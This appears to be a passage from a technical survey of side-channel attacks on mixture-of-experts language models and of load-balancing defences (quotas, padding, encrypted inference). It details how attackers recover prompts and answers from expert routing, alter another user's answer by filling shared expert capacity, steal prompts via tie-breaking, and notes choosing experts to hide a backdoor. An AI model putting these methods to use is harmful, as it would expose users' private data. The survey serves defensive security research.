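| TinyMixtral | 0.7 billion (0.4 billion) | 4 | no |
| DeepSeek-VL2 (text and images) | 3.4 billion (1.0 billion) | 64 | yes |

The models ran on a 12-core AMD Threadripper Pro processor or an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. The attacker is a malicious program on the user's computer or another tenant of the same cloud server. For the attacks on the AMD processor, the attacker has to share a core with the model. For the attacks on the graphics card, it needs access to performance counters or a copy of the model's library in shared memory.

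Two of the channels reveal expert load during prefill, and two reveal the expert set for each token during decoding. The table gives the correlation between measured and true load, or the share of active experts that the attacker identified correctly. The last column shows how much the measurements slowed the model down.

| Hardware | What the attacker observes | What it reveals | Accuracy | Slowdown |
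|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | How heavily the model uses two shared caches | Expert load | 0.901 | 1.2% |
| Graphics card | How many threads each expert uses | Expert load | 0.993 | 7.9% |
| Processor | Which experts' weights the model has brought into memory | Expert set | 99.2% | 4.4% |
| Graphics card | Which memory-address translations the card has used recently | Expert set | 94.3% | 5.0% |

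On the processor, the experts run one after another, and each takes time proportional to its number of tokens. An expert consists of three matrix multiplications. The program uses many different instructions when it starts or finishes a multiplication, and only a short loop in between, so peaks in instruction-cache use mark where each expert's work begins and ends. The attacker missed about 2% of these points because of system noise, and used the second cache to correct for this.

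A graphics card processes an expert's tokens in parallel, so a higher load uses more threads. In the team's example, the number of threads matched the load perfectly.

The two channels for the expert set detect whether the model has used an expert's weights, much as Jo and colleagues detected which individual neurons were active. The graphics-card channel is less accurate because neighbouring experts share an entry in the card's table of address translations. In one trace, experts 60, 62 and 63 were active, and expert 61 wrongly appeared to be active too.

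### Illnesses recovered from expert load

Before using any side channel, the team recorded the true loads in software to find out whether they depended on the subject of the prompt. DeepSeek-V2 Lite has 1,664 experts, with 64 in each of its 26 MoE layers. The team compared 100 prompts about each of two illnesses and counted the experts whose average load differed with a $t$ value above 4.5. The loads of 353 experts (21%) differed between the common cold and haemophilia, and those of 85 (5%) differed between liver cancer and colon cancer. Chance would rarely produce even one such difference among 1,664 experts.

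A difference between averages doesn't mean that an attacker can classify a single prompt, so the team tested that separately. They generated 10,000 prompts from synthetic health records and trained a small neural network on the loads from 8,000 of them. They then used the network to identify the illness in each of the other 2,000 from a list of 116. Random guessing would be right 0.86% of the time. Collecting the training data took about an hour.

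Some prompts followed a template and differed only in a few details, such as the patient's age, blood type, illness and latest bill. Others were free text written by a language model. Short prompts had about 50 tokens and long ones about 150.

| Correct illness | DeepSeek-V2 Lite | Qwen1.5-MoE | TinyMixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, short | 99.9% | 100% | 47.3% |
| Template, long | 97.9% | 96.0% | 53.8% |
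| Template not used in training | 95.4% | 96.8% | 16.6% |
| Free text, short | 56.5% | 74.4% | 9.5% |
| Free text, long | 68.8% | 94.5% | 8.2% |

A template makes the attack much easier because most tokens stay the same, so nearly all the variation in load comes from the private details. This is realistic for hospital software that fills in a form and sends it to a model, but less so for a patient typing a question.

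Ding and colleagues say that short prompts leak more because the private details make up a larger share of the text. That holds for age and blood type, but in free text the illness leaked more often from DeepSeek and Qwen when the prompt was long. A longer message may well mention more symptoms and treatments, each of which affects the load.

In the complete attack on DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the team measured the load through the side channels instead of recording it in software. With short templated prompts, they identified the illness in 99.8% of cases on both the processor and the graphics card, almost the same as with the true loads. With short free text, even the true loads let them identify it in only 56.5% of cases. The attacker also has to know in advance that the prompt concerns one of the 116 illnesses, and what such prompts look like.

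Images leak in the same way. The team used the loads in DeepSeek-VL2 to predict 40 yes-or-no features of celebrities' faces, with an average accuracy of 85.3%. That figure is hard to interpret because some of the features the attack predicted best, such as baldness and wearing a hat, are presumably rare, so always answering "no" would also score well. The team got a stronger result when it picked the right person out of 300 in 25% of cases, compared with 0.3% for guessing.

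### Answers recovered from expert sets

Decoding reveals more than prefill because the attacker sees a separate expert set for each token. Some sets are easier to tell apart than others. The team found 333 experts whose use differed significantly between the tokens "I" and ";", but only 87 between the digits 1 and 2.

To reconstruct answers, the team trained a logistic regression model to predict each token from its expert set. With the true expert sets from DeepSeek-V2 Lite, the model recovered 93.6% of the tokens in answers to general prompts, 91.5% in medical answers and 91.9% in financial ones. With expert sets inferred through the side channels, it recovered 92.8% of the tokens in answers to general prompts on the processor and 82.5% on the graphics card.

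Many of the errors preserved the meaning, such as "home" for "house", but others changed facts. In an answer about Nvidia, 1999 became 1989, as one might expect if the model routes different digits to similar experts. An attacker could therefore learn the subject and most of the wording of an answer, but couldn't rely on a dose or an account number in it.

The attacker also needs suitable training data. When the team trained the decoder on medical answers and used it on general ones, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 67.8%. Training on all three sets together raised it to 92.6%, but collecting that data took 193 hours of computing, compared with 54 to 75 hours for a single set. An attacker has to do this only once for each model.

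Other users of the same model also make the attack harder. The team ran up to four competing copies of the model alongside the victim's and measured how many active experts the attacker could still identify.

| Competing workloads | None | One | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | 99.2% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Graphics card | 94.3% | 85.1% | 78.5% | 68.3% | 68.4% |

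Accuracy levels off because the hardware can run only three of these processes at once. The team expects the two load channels to be less affected, since the caches belong to a single core and the performance counters record each process's work separately. The competing workloads were separate processes, but commercial services often combine several users' requests into one batch. An observer would then see the sum of their loads, which makes the problem harder than the one the team solved.

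### Did balancing losses make the leak worse?

DeepSeek and Qwen, whose developers used balancing losses, leaked far more than TinyMixtral, whose developers did not. This confirms that balancing in training doesn't hide the prompt, but it doesn't show that balancing caused the larger leak, because the models differ in other ways. TinyMixtral is much smaller, and its 12 layers of 4 experts give an attacker 48 loads per prompt, compared with 1,664 for DeepSeek-V2 Lite. There are also only 6 possible sets of experts for a token in each TinyMixtral layer, compared with about 75 million in each DeepSeek layer.

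Ding and colleagues attribute the difference to specialisation, since models with many small experts give each a narrower role. That is plausible, but the comparison can't separate the effect of specialisation from that of the number of experts or the balancing loss. Isolating the effect of the loss would require training the same model with and without it, and ideally with global balancing as well, then running the same attack on each version. MoEcho did not include DeepSeek-V3, whose bias adjustment leaves experts freer to specialise, and the team listed newer designs of this kind as future work.

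### Recovering ordinary text from expert sets

The answers in the MoEcho tests came from a few narrow datasets. Nuriyev and Kulp used web pages, which vary much more. They studied only the decoding problem, assuming that the attacker already knew which experts the router had picked for each token, but not their order or scores. They recorded these expert sets directly from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model with 24 layers and 32 experts per layer, 4 of them active for each token.

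A calculation shows why so little data can be enough. Four experts out of 32 can form 35,960 different sets, which is 15.1 bits per layer at most, so the upper limit for 24 layers is

$$24 \cdot \log_2 \binom{32}{4} \approx 363 \text{ bits per token.}$$

Nuriyev and Kulp lowered the limit to 206 bits by accounting for the fact that the router uses some sets of experts much more often than others. The true amount is lower still because the layers' choices overlap. But identifying one of the model's 201,088 possible tokens takes less than 18 bits.

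Their best decoder recovered 91.2% of tokens by processing 32 of them together, and the right token was among its ten best guesses 94.8% of the time. They trained it on 100 million tokens and tested it on 10 million others. The decoder's success rate is no higher than that of Ding and colleagues' simpler method, but the tasks were very different because Ding and colleagues' decoder had a smaller vocabulary to choose from and each DeepSeek layer has far more possible expert sets.

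Real measurements contain errors, so Nuriyev and Kulp also replaced a fraction $p$ of the observed experts with random ones. Accuracy fell as $p$ rose, but the noise did not eliminate the leak. Each token activates 96 experts over the 24 layers, so at $p = 0.1$ about 86 of them are still correct, and the surrounding tokens help to compensate for the errors. Random replacement is a crude model of side-channel errors, though. In MoEcho's graphics-card channel, for example, most errors involved neighbouring experts, a pattern that an attacker could learn to correct for.

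This attack needs the expert set for every token of the prompt, whereas MoEcho's prefill channels give only the load. Splitting a model across several machines may expose the sets more directly, since someone with access to a machine that holds particular experts can see which tokens arrive there. Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that operators should protect records of expert choices as carefully as the text.

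### Expert load and private training data

Operators often keep router records to monitor their systems, but these records can also reveal which texts a company used to fine-tune its model. Tan and colleagues tested this on three MoE models with scientific papers, computer code and Wikipedia articles. Their attacker attempts membership inference, which means determining whether a particular text was in the fine-tuning data. The attacker sees the model's output probabilities and router records, and fine-tunes other copies of the public model to learn how these differ between texts in the fine-tuning data and texts outside it.

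The team set the attack to wrongly flag 1% of the texts that were not in the training data, and measured what share of the training texts it correctly identified. Using output probabilities alone, it identified 67% to 94%. Adding the router's average probabilities raised this by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points across the nine combinations of model and text. The gains were similar, at 2.8 to 10.4 points, when the attacker saw only how often the router selected each expert instead of its average probabilities. This frequency is the expert load divided by the length of the text.

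Expert load modestly improves an attack that is already strong without it. The router does not have to memorise anything, because the gain was just as large when the team kept the router fixed during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still changes the router's inputs, which affects the experts it chooses.

The side channels in MoEcho could in principle supply the same data. Tan and colleagues also mention GateBleed, a 2025 attack that inferred expert choices from hardware timing and separately used the same kind of signal for membership inference. Balanced computation might block a hardware observer, but it would not protect logs that record the router's real choices. Adding enough noise to the logs to cut the gain from 8.4 points to 1.6 also made them less useful, reducing the correlation between logged and true loads to 0.59.

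Fine-tuning can leave a pattern that an attacker can recognise without any candidate text to test. In *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and Li (2026) identified the experts that a fine-tuned model relies on most. They let the model generate text without a prompt and observed its routing and output scores. They warn that an attacker could use this to choose experts in which to hide a backdoor.

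### The proposal to balance expert load

The idea of using balanced computation against these attacks comes from a single sentence in the MoEcho paper. Ding and colleagues list it as a possible defence that "can effectively obscure the expert load", but they did not test it. Nuriyev and Kulp later suggested similar defences, including balanced workloads and dummy computation, and also left evaluation to future work.

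Ding and colleagues cite DNN-Alias for their sentence, but it evens out a network's fixed layers, not loads that change with the prompt. To balance an MoE layer, the software would have to add a different amount of dummy work for each prompt, or give every expert the same number of tokens regardless of what the router chose.

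## Equalising expert load by quotas and padding, 2025 and 2026

The first measurements of balanced expert load came from the neighbouring field of encrypted inference, where a server runs a model on data it cannot read. Encryption hides the tokens' contents, but the server may still see how many tokens each expert processes, because that number determines how much the server has to compute. It can then learn the load without any side channel in the hardware. Developers of encrypted MoE systems have therefore tried several methods of hiding expert load.

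### The same prompt under three policies

In the 8-token example, the router makes 16 assignments and the experts' loads are 7, 5, 3 and 1. The simplest way to balance them is all-experts execution, which runs every expert on every token and gives the unselected experts zero weight. Layer-maximum padding adds dummy tokens to each expert until it has as many tokens as the busiest expert in the layer. A fixed quota gives every expert exactly $t$ tokens, adding dummies if there are too few and dropping tokens if there are too many. The table gives the amount of computation in slots, where a slot is one real or dummy token processed by one expert.

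| Policy | Visible loads | Slots | Dummies | Dropped assignments | What the loads reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 7, 5, 3, 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | All four loads |
| All-experts execution | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 16 | 0 | Only the prompt's length |
| Layer-maximum padding | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 28 | 12 | 0 | The busiest expert's load |
| Quota of 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | Only the prompt's length |

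With a quota of 4, expert 1 drops three tokens and expert 2 drops one, while expert 3 receives one dummy and expert 4 receives three. The experts do no more work than before, but the layer's output changes. Token 1, for instance, goes to experts 1 and 2. If one drops it, the token loses that expert's result. If both drop it, the token leaves the layer unchanged, because the layer only adds the experts' results to its input.

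The other two policies leave the output unchanged and cost more. With $m$ tokens, $n$ experts and $k$ experts per token, the router makes $mk$ assignments and all-experts execution uses $mn$ slots, so the expert computation grows by a factor of

$$\frac{mn}{mk} = \frac{n}{k}.$$

This factor is 2 in the example and 60/4 = 15 in QwenMoE, which picks 4 of its 60 experts for each token. For layer-maximum padding, the factor is the busiest expert's load divided by the average load, here 7/4 or 1.75. It can't exceed $n/k$, because an expert can receive at most all $m$ tokens, but it can still be large. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, found that the busiest expert in one layer of OLMoE, a small open model, had more than seven times the average load. Padding that layer to its maximum would multiply its expert computation by more than seven.

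When a model decodes a single answer, the policies all run every expert. Each expert is assigned either one token or none, so padding to the maximum gives every expert one token, and a quota must be at least one token per expert to be useful. Quotas and padding can therefore save work compared with all-experts execution only when a layer processes many tokens at once, as in prefill.

### How CryptoMoE fills its quotas in secret

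Zhou and colleagues built CryptoMoE for a client who wants to hide a prompt from the server and a server that wants to hide its weights from the client. The two compute the answer together using homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and secret sharing, which splits each number into two random-looking parts that add up to the original. Each party holds one part. The protection assumes that both follow the protocol, though either may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives.

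CryptoMoE sets the quota as a multiple of the average load, $mk/n$ (4 in the example). Zhou and colleagues regard the average as the smallest sensible quota, since it requires as much computation as the unprotected model, but they recommend twice the average because real loads are uneven.

CryptoMoE also found that it matters a great deal which tokens an expert drops. It keeps the tokens that the router weighted most highly for that expert. Suppose expert 2 has room for four tokens but receives tokens 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, with weights of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.2. It drops token 8, which loses the 0.2 share of its result from expert 2 but keeps the 0.8 share from expert 3.

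Neither party may learn which tokens an expert keeps, so they make the choice on secret-shared numbers. For expert 4, they compare each of the 16 assignments with the number 4, then multiply the result, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, by the router's weight for that assignment. Only token 7 goes to expert 4, so one entry keeps its weight and the other 15 become 0. The parties then select the four highest entries, which are token 7's and three zeros.

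To fetch the tokens, the parties turn each selected position into a row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They multiply the matrix of these four rows by the full list of tokens to pick out four tokens, using the same calculation as a constant-time table lookup. The dummies are other tokens from the same prompt. After expert 4 has processed all four, the parties multiply its outputs by the transpose of that matrix, scaled by the weights. This puts token 7's result back in its place and multiplies the other three by 0.

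Selecting by weight first keeps the added running time low. CipherPrune, an earlier system for encrypted models, exchanges whole tokens while it sorts them, and each token is a long list of numbers. When Zhou and colleagues adapted CipherPrune's method to experts, the running time increased by 82%. Their own method sorts only the weights and increases it by 18%.

Equal quotas can also speed up inference. Since every expert has the same number of tokens, the server can pack tokens for different experts into one ciphertext. This reduces the number of rotations, which are slow on encrypted data, by a factor of $n$. As a result, CryptoMoE sometimes runs faster than a version that reveals the router's choices and so has uneven expert loads.

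### Accuracy at different quotas

The team tested three models on eight sets of common-sense questions. The times below are for a fast local network.

| | DeepSeekMoE | OLMoE | QwenMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a quota | 62.2% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| Quota of twice the average, highest weights kept | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.0% |
| Quota equal to the average, highest weights kept | 59.8% | 59.8% | 60.2% |
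| Quota of twice the average, random tokens kept | 57.9% | 50.9% | 55.1% |
| Minutes per token, all-experts execution | 2.33 | 0.99 | 1.98 |
| Minutes per token, quota of twice the average | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Minutes per token, router's choices revealed | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

With the larger quota, CryptoMoE is 2.8 to 3.5 times as fast as all-experts execution. Zhou and colleagues report that it keeps 99.2% of the original accuracy on average, but in their table that is the figure for OLMoE, the worst of the three models, and the other two keep slightly more. In the text, they also put the loss from dropping random tokens at up to 7%, but OLMoE lost 12 percentage points.

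The accuracy figures for the smaller quota come from the version that moves tokens by CipherPrune's method, which also ranks them by weight. The eight scores printed for QwenMoE average 59.3%, so that column probably contains a misprint. Cutting the quota to the average load lowers accuracy by roughly two to three points. This may be acceptable for some uses, but it is a large loss for a system whose developers chose an MoE model for its quality.

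On a slower network with longer delays, the advantage over all-experts execution shrinks to between 1.7 and 2.2 times, because selecting the highest weights takes many rounds of messages. DeepSeekMoE then needs 4.81 minutes per token with CryptoMoE and 3.48 with the router's choices revealed. Even the shortest of these times, about 20 seconds per token, is far too long for a chat service. Encryption, rather than balancing, accounts for almost all of that time.

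Larger models seem to tolerate quotas about as well. Mixtral lost no accuracy with a quota equal to the average load, and Llama 4 Scout kept 98.8% of its accuracy with a quota of twice the average. Mixtral routes each token to 2 of 8 experts, so its busiest expert can never have more than four times the average load, which limits how much a quota can cut off. The team measured only accuracy on these two models because the encrypted versions did not fit in memory.

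An experiment without encryption gave similar results. To speed up the OLMoE model, He et al. limited how many tokens each expert could accept. With a limit of twice the average load, keeping the highest-weighted tokens left the average score at 64.0%, the same as without a limit, while dropping random tokens lowered it to 61.3%. With a limit of 1.5 times the average, the scores were 63.1% and 59.1%, and dropping whichever tokens came last lowered the score to 55.1%. When the limit equalled the average load, the score on one set of science questions fell from 54.5% to 50.4% when the highest-weighted tokens were kept, and to 40.5% when random tokens were dropped.

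Both teams find that weights are a good guide to which tokens matter. For OLMoE at twice the average load, He and colleagues report a loss of 2.7 points from random dropping, while Zhou and colleagues report 12.1. The teams used partly different tests and may have put different numbers of tokens through a layer at once, which would change how uneven the loads were.

A limit alone is not a defence, because the loads still vary with the prompt. In the example, a limit of 4 without dummies gives loads of 4, 4, 3 and 1. He and colleagues also tried filling the free places with other real tokens, by letting them use experts on their own processor in addition to those the router had picked. On Mixtral this raised the average score by 0.2%. Like the Montgomery ladder, it replaces some dummy work with useful work. But some places may stay empty, so a private version would still need dummies to fill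 them.

### Selecting one expert's weights instead

A quota sends an equal number of tokens to each expert. *SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead brings the selected expert's weights to the token. It also has a client with a secret prompt and a server with secret weights, and it picks one expert per token.

The client and server first compute an encrypted list $s_1, \dots, s_n$ that contains a 1 for the chosen expert and a 0 for every other. The server then adds up the weights of all the experts, each multiplied by its entry:

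$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i W_i$$

If the router picked expert 2 of 4, the list is 0, 1, 0, 0 and the sum equals $W_2$. The server does the same calculation whichever expert the router picked, and it can't read the encrypted result. The two parties then run one expert with the resulting weights. The system uses no quota, so it drops no tokens. On three language tests, its scores differed from the ordinary model's by at most 0.1 points.

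Multiplying an encrypted token by encrypted weights takes more computation than using ordinary weights, but the system does this for only one expert, so the total grows slowly with the number of experts. In a small model on a fast network, going from 32 to 128 experts raised the running time from 2.04 to 2.52 minutes. BumbleBee, an earlier encrypted system, had to run every expert, and its running time rose from 3.51 to 9.76 minutes. Shen and colleagues' system exchanged about 0.8 gigabytes of data with either number of experts, while BumbleBee's traffic rose from 2.04 to 5.81 gigabytes.

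These tests used only eight tokens. Tokens that need different experts need different encrypted weights, so the selection step would presumably have to be repeated for each of them, and a long prompt could become very slow to process. Zhou and colleagues say that CryptoMoE, by contrast, works less well on inputs of fewer than 64 tokens, because a few tokens spread very unevenly over 60 or so experts. Selecting weights may therefore suit decoding better, where the model processes one token at a time.

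The method would not help much on an ordinary, unencrypted server. Multiplying every expert's weights by 0 or 1 takes about as many multiplications as running every expert on one token, and the server would have to read all the weights from memory either way. Shen and colleagues save time because encrypted computation adds other overhead, especially messages between the two parties, and their method incurs this overhead for one expert instead of all of them.

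### When users share a quota

If several users' requests in one batch share a quota, one user's tokens can take places that would otherwise have gone to another user's tokens. Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, used this to change another user's answer.

They ran Mixtral on a batch of eight 12-token prompts. The victim's prompt asked for the sum of 1 and 1, and the attacker controlled the other seven, which were placed ahead of it. Mixtral normally has no limit on expert load, so they capped each expert at 38 tokens, about 1.6 times the average load, and had experts accept tokens in order of arrival. The attacker then changed words at random and kept the changes that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens filled all 38 places at one expert, leaving no room for the victim's one token routed there. The model's most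 likely answer changed from 2 to 1.

The attack failed when the limit was at least twice the average, when the victim's prompt came first, and when the target was the standard version of Mixtral. But random search is a weak method, and Hayes and colleagues expect a better one to do more damage.

The same competition for places can reveal a user's prompt as well as change an answer. In *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) used it to extract prompts under expert-choice routing, in which each expert picks its tokens from the whole batch. This routing gives the experts equal loads, but that does not prevent the attack, because the attacker sends their own prompts and looks at the answers.

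Suppose the attacker already knows that a secret message begins with "th" and guesses that the next letter is "e". They submit "the" as a prompt in the same batch. They also submit prompts full of tokens that score highly for one expert, so that this expert has only one place left. If the guess is right, the victim's "e" and the attacker's "e" follow the same text and receive exactly the same score. The software breaks the tie by giving the place to whichever token comes first in the batch. The attacker runs the batch twice, swapping the order of the two prompts, and checks whether their own "e" gets the place only when it comes first. If the guess is wrong, the scores differ and the order makes no difference.

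The team used this method to recover 996 of 1,000 common English words, or 4,833 of 4,838 letters, with about 100 queries per letter. The attacker had a copy of the model, decided how to arrange the batch, and could have the victim's message processed repeatedly alongside their own prompts. The team used only the first two layers of Mixtral, changed its routing, and rounded the router's numbers to make ties more common. To interpret each answer, the attacker had to consider which experts had processed a token. Two layers of eight experts allow 65,536 combinations, and each further layer multiplies that number by 256. Yona and colleagues say the attack isn't currently feasible against real systems, but they expect others could improve it.

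A quota that keeps the tokens with the highest weights could have the same flaw, because it must also break ties when two users' tokens compete for the last place. The problem does not arise in the setting CryptoMoE describes, where all the tokens belong to one client. For shared servers, Yona and colleagues recommend keeping each user's data independent of other users' data in the batch. A separate quota for each request would do this, since tokens would compete only with others from the same prompt. Random batch orders and larger limits, which both teams discuss in some form, make the attacks harder but do not remove their cause.

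Separate quotas drop more tokens than a shared one. For the two earlier prompts with opposite loads (7, 5, 3, 1 and 1, 3, 5, 7), a shared quota of 8 drops nothing. With separate quotas of 4, each prompt loses 4 assignments, for a total of 8 of the 32.

This makes CryptoMoE's accuracy results less reassuring than they look. Zhou and colleagues processed 16 questions at a time, each about 64 tokens long, and applied the quota to the whole batch. Accuracy improved as they pooled more tokens, up to about 2,000, and the smallest pool they report had about 500. A single short question with its own quota would probably lose more accuracy. A long prompt has enough tokens, but if it is all about one subject, its loads may still be very uneven because experts specialise.

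### Measuring the leak from padded loads

Layer-maximum padding drops no tokens, so one user's tokens can't displace another's. *CipherGenome* gives the most detailed measurements of how much this padding hides. In its system, the client runs the router and most other parts of the model locally, encrypts the tokens for each expert and sends them to rented servers. Encryption hides the contents of these jobs from the computer that forwards them, but not their sizes. The model has 24 layers of 8 experts and routes each token to 2 experts.

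The encryption works in blocks of 256 slots, so even without deliberate padding the client rounds each expert's load up to a multiple of 256, which is a form of bucketing. The observer sees 192 block counts for each prompt, one for each expert in each layer. The table gives fuller results for the test described earlier, in which a classifier uses these counts to identify the source genome from 16 candidates.

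| Padding | Accuracy, 1,024 tokens | Slots | Accuracy, 4,096 tokens | Slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond 256-slot blocks | 54.9% | 1.00 | 78.8% | 1.00 |
| Layer maximum, 256-slot blocks | 8.9% | 1.38 | 23.3% | 1.22 |
| Layer maximum, steps of 16 tokens | 25.0% | 0.95 | 43.8% | 1.12 |
| Full padding | 6.25% | 2.71 | not reported | not reported |

Slots are given relative to the first row. Full padding produces the same load as running all experts, so the observer can only guess, and the team entered the 6.25% expected from guessing without running a classifier. For layer-maximum padding in blocks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.6% to 15.2%, so the true accuracy may be no better than guessing or more than twice as good.

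By the formula $n/k$, full padding should use 8/2 = 4 times as many slots, not 2.71. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it follows from the rounding, because 2.71 compares full padding with an unpadded mode that already rounds each expert's load up to whole blocks. A prompt of 1,024 tokens makes 2,048 assignments in each layer, and full padding uses 8 · 1,024 = 8,192 slots, four times as many. The unpadded mode also uses more than 2,048 slots, since an expert with 257 tokens takes up two whole blocks. Dividing 8,192 by 2.71 gives about 3,020 slots per layer for the unpadded mode, so rounding adds nearly half to the 2,048 assignments.

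Padding in steps of 16 tokens seems to have negative overhead for the same reason. Its figure of 0.95 corresponds to about 2,870 slots per layer, fewer than the block-based mode uses but 40% more than the number of real assignments. For a client that already sends tokens in steps of 16, which CipherGenome also allows, the padding would add most of that 40% as overhead.

The slot counts also suggest why padding in blocks hides so much more than padding in steps of 16. At 1.38 times the baseline, each expert takes up about 2.04 blocks on average, so the busiest expert must have needed two blocks in almost every layer, whichever genome the prompt came from. With steps of 16, the observer can tell a busiest load of 350 from one of 370, and those small differences carry information about the sequence.

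Padding to the layer maximum in blocks raised the time for a 1,024-token prompt by 20%, from 6.85 to 8.23 seconds, and the data sent per token by 35%. The same model took 1.33 seconds without encryption. The paper gives no running time for full padding.

As printed, the published algorithm pads only experts that have at least one token, so an observer can see which experts were idle. This probably matters little for 1,024 tokens and 8 experts, since few experts will be idle. If the system were extended to decoding, where each token uses 2 of 8 experts, the padding would reveal the token's whole expert set. Sending dummy tokens to idle experts as well would fix this.

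### How many bits padding can leak

Accuracy figures describe particular classifiers, and a better one might do more with the same numbers. The paper doesn't calculate a limit that holds for every classifier, but counting the possible observations gives one, as it does for bucketed running times. Assume that idle experts receive padding too, so the observer sees one number per layer. The busiest expert's load is at least the average, 1,024 · 2/8 = 256, and at most 1,024. In blocks of 256, it can take only four values: 1, 2, 3 or 4 blocks. Over 24 layers, the leak is at most

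$$24 \cdot \log_2 4 = 48 \text{ bits.}$$

In steps of 16 tokens, the possible values are 256, 272, 288 and so on up to 1,024. There are 49 of them, so the limit becomes

$$24 \cdot \log_2 49 \approx 135 \text{ bits.}$$

Identifying one of 16 genomes takes only 4 bits, so neither limit rules out a perfect attack. The block counts probably leak far less than 48 bits, because their four possible values are not equally likely. If the busiest expert needs two blocks in 96% of cases and three in the rest, which fits the average of 2.04, the observer learns at most about 6 bits from all 24 layers. Some of that information may be unrelated to which genome it is.

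The busiest load can take more values when prompts are longer. With 4,096 tokens, it lies between 1,024 and 4,096, which allows 13 values in blocks of 256 and 193 in steps of 16. The limits rise to about 89 bits with blocks of 256 and 182 bits with steps of 16. This fits the measured increase in accuracy from 8.9% to 23.3% with the blocks and from 25.0% to 43.8% with the finer steps. An operator who wants the same protection for longer prompts would have to use larger blocks.

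With a short prompt of 256 tokens, by contrast, no expert can receive more than 256, so every active expert takes up exactly one block. In a separate test with 12 genomes and no added padding, the classifier was right 8.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. The eight blocks hold 2,048 slots for 512 assignments, so rounding up here is equivalent to full padding and uses four times as many slots as there are assignments.

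All these limits apply to a single prompt. The team cut its test sequences from stretches of 6,000 DNA bases, while a complete bacterial genome usually has millions. A client analysing a whole genome would send hundreds of prompts, each with its own 24 numbers, and an observer who knew they belonged together could combine them. The experiments classified each sequence separately, so an accuracy of 8.9% for one prompt doesn't show that a whole genome would stay hidden.

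## The cost of equal expert load on serving hardware

Ding and colleagues and Nuriyev and Kulp suggested balancing expert load as a defence, but nobody appears to have measured how much it slows inference on ordinary graphics processors (GPUs). Results from encrypted inference, such as those in *CipherGenome*, don't apply here because encryption takes up most of the running time. But engineers trying to speed up MoE models have measured how long GPUs take to run different numbers of experts on different numbers of tokens, and their figures allow a rough estimate.

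### Reading weights and doing arithmetic

To run an expert, a GPU first copies the expert's weights from its main memory to the chip and then multiplies them with the tokens. Copying takes the same time for one token as for fifty, while the arithmetic grows with every token. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, describe the running time of an MoE layer as

$$\text{time} = bT + aW$$

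where $T$ is the number of experts with at least one token, $b$ is the time to read one expert's weights, $W$ is the number of slots, and $a$ is the time for the arithmetic in one slot. A dummy token always adds to $W$. If it goes to an expert that would otherwise be idle, it also adds to $T$.

By one estimate, an expert needs to process roughly 100 to 200 tokens at once before the arithmetic takes as long as reading its weights from memory. A long prompt can supply that many during prefill. In decoding, each request contributes only one token at a time, so a model like Qwen3, which picks 8 of 128 experts for each token, would need about 1,600 simultaneous requests to give each expert 100 tokens.

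*RankCast* (Fu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the overhead of padding. With all experts active, decoding time changed by less than 1.3% as the load rose from 1 to 64 tokens per expert, whereas prefill time grew linearly beyond 512 tokens. In decoding, then, extra tokens for an active expert add almost no time, and the overhead comes from activating idle experts.

Oncescu and colleagues encountered this by accident when the serving program SGLang padded batches of seven requests with a dummy token to reach a standard size of eight. The padded batches took longer than real batches of eight because the dummy token activated more additional experts than a real eighth token did.

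### Decoding a single answer

When decoding a single answer, a server must run every expert to hide the expert sets, whichever policy it uses. For DeepSeek-V2 Lite, this multiplies both the expert weights read and the expert arithmetic by 64/6, or about 10.7.

The whole model slows down by less than its expert layers do, because it also spends time on attention and other steps. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (Ranjan, Teru and colleagues, 2026) profiled Qwen3-30B on an Nvidia H100 while it decoded a single answer. The MoE layers held 67% of the weights but took only 33% of the running time. Running all 128 experts instead of 8 is 16 times the expert work. If expert time also rose 16-fold, each token would take 0.67 + 16 · 0.33, or about 6 times as long. However, the MoE layers used only 45–49% of the GPU's peak memory bandwidth, and a larger job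 might use more. If it reached the peak, the slowdown would be about threefold.

Speculative decoding reduces the relative overhead, because the large model checks several draft tokens at once and so already uses more experts. With four tokens at a time, Qwen3-30B used 19.5 experts per layer on average, so running all 128 would mean reading 6.6 times as much expert data, compared with 16 times for a single token. The four tokens would have used 29.1 experts if the router had picked evenly and at random, but neighbouring tokens often share experts.

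### Decoding many answers at once

Servers usually decode answers for many users in one batch, and different users' tokens wake different experts. If the router uses all $n$ experts equally often and picks $k$ of them independently for each token, a given expert has a chance of $1 - k/n$ of being left out by any one token. The expected share of experts that a batch of $B$ tokens leaves untouched is therefore

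$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)^B.$$

The table applies this formula to DeepSeek-V2 Lite. The figures are calculations, not measurements. The last column shows how much more weight data the GPU would read if it ran every expert.

| Batch size | Experts left untouched | Experts used, of 64 | Reading with all experts active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.6% | 6 | 10.7 times |
| 4 | 67.5% | 20.8 | 3.1 times |
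| 16 | 20.7% | 50.8 | 1.26 times |
| 64 | 0.2% | 63.9 | 1.002 times |

For a large batch, the server reads nearly all the weights anyway, so balancing the load mainly adds arithmetic. Fu and colleagues measured almost no extra time from that arithmetic when each expert had at most 64 tokens. A server with a batch of 64 tokens could therefore make the loads exactly equal by running every expert on every token. This would add little more than the time needed to read the weights of the few experts that would otherwise be idle, though it would also use more electricity.

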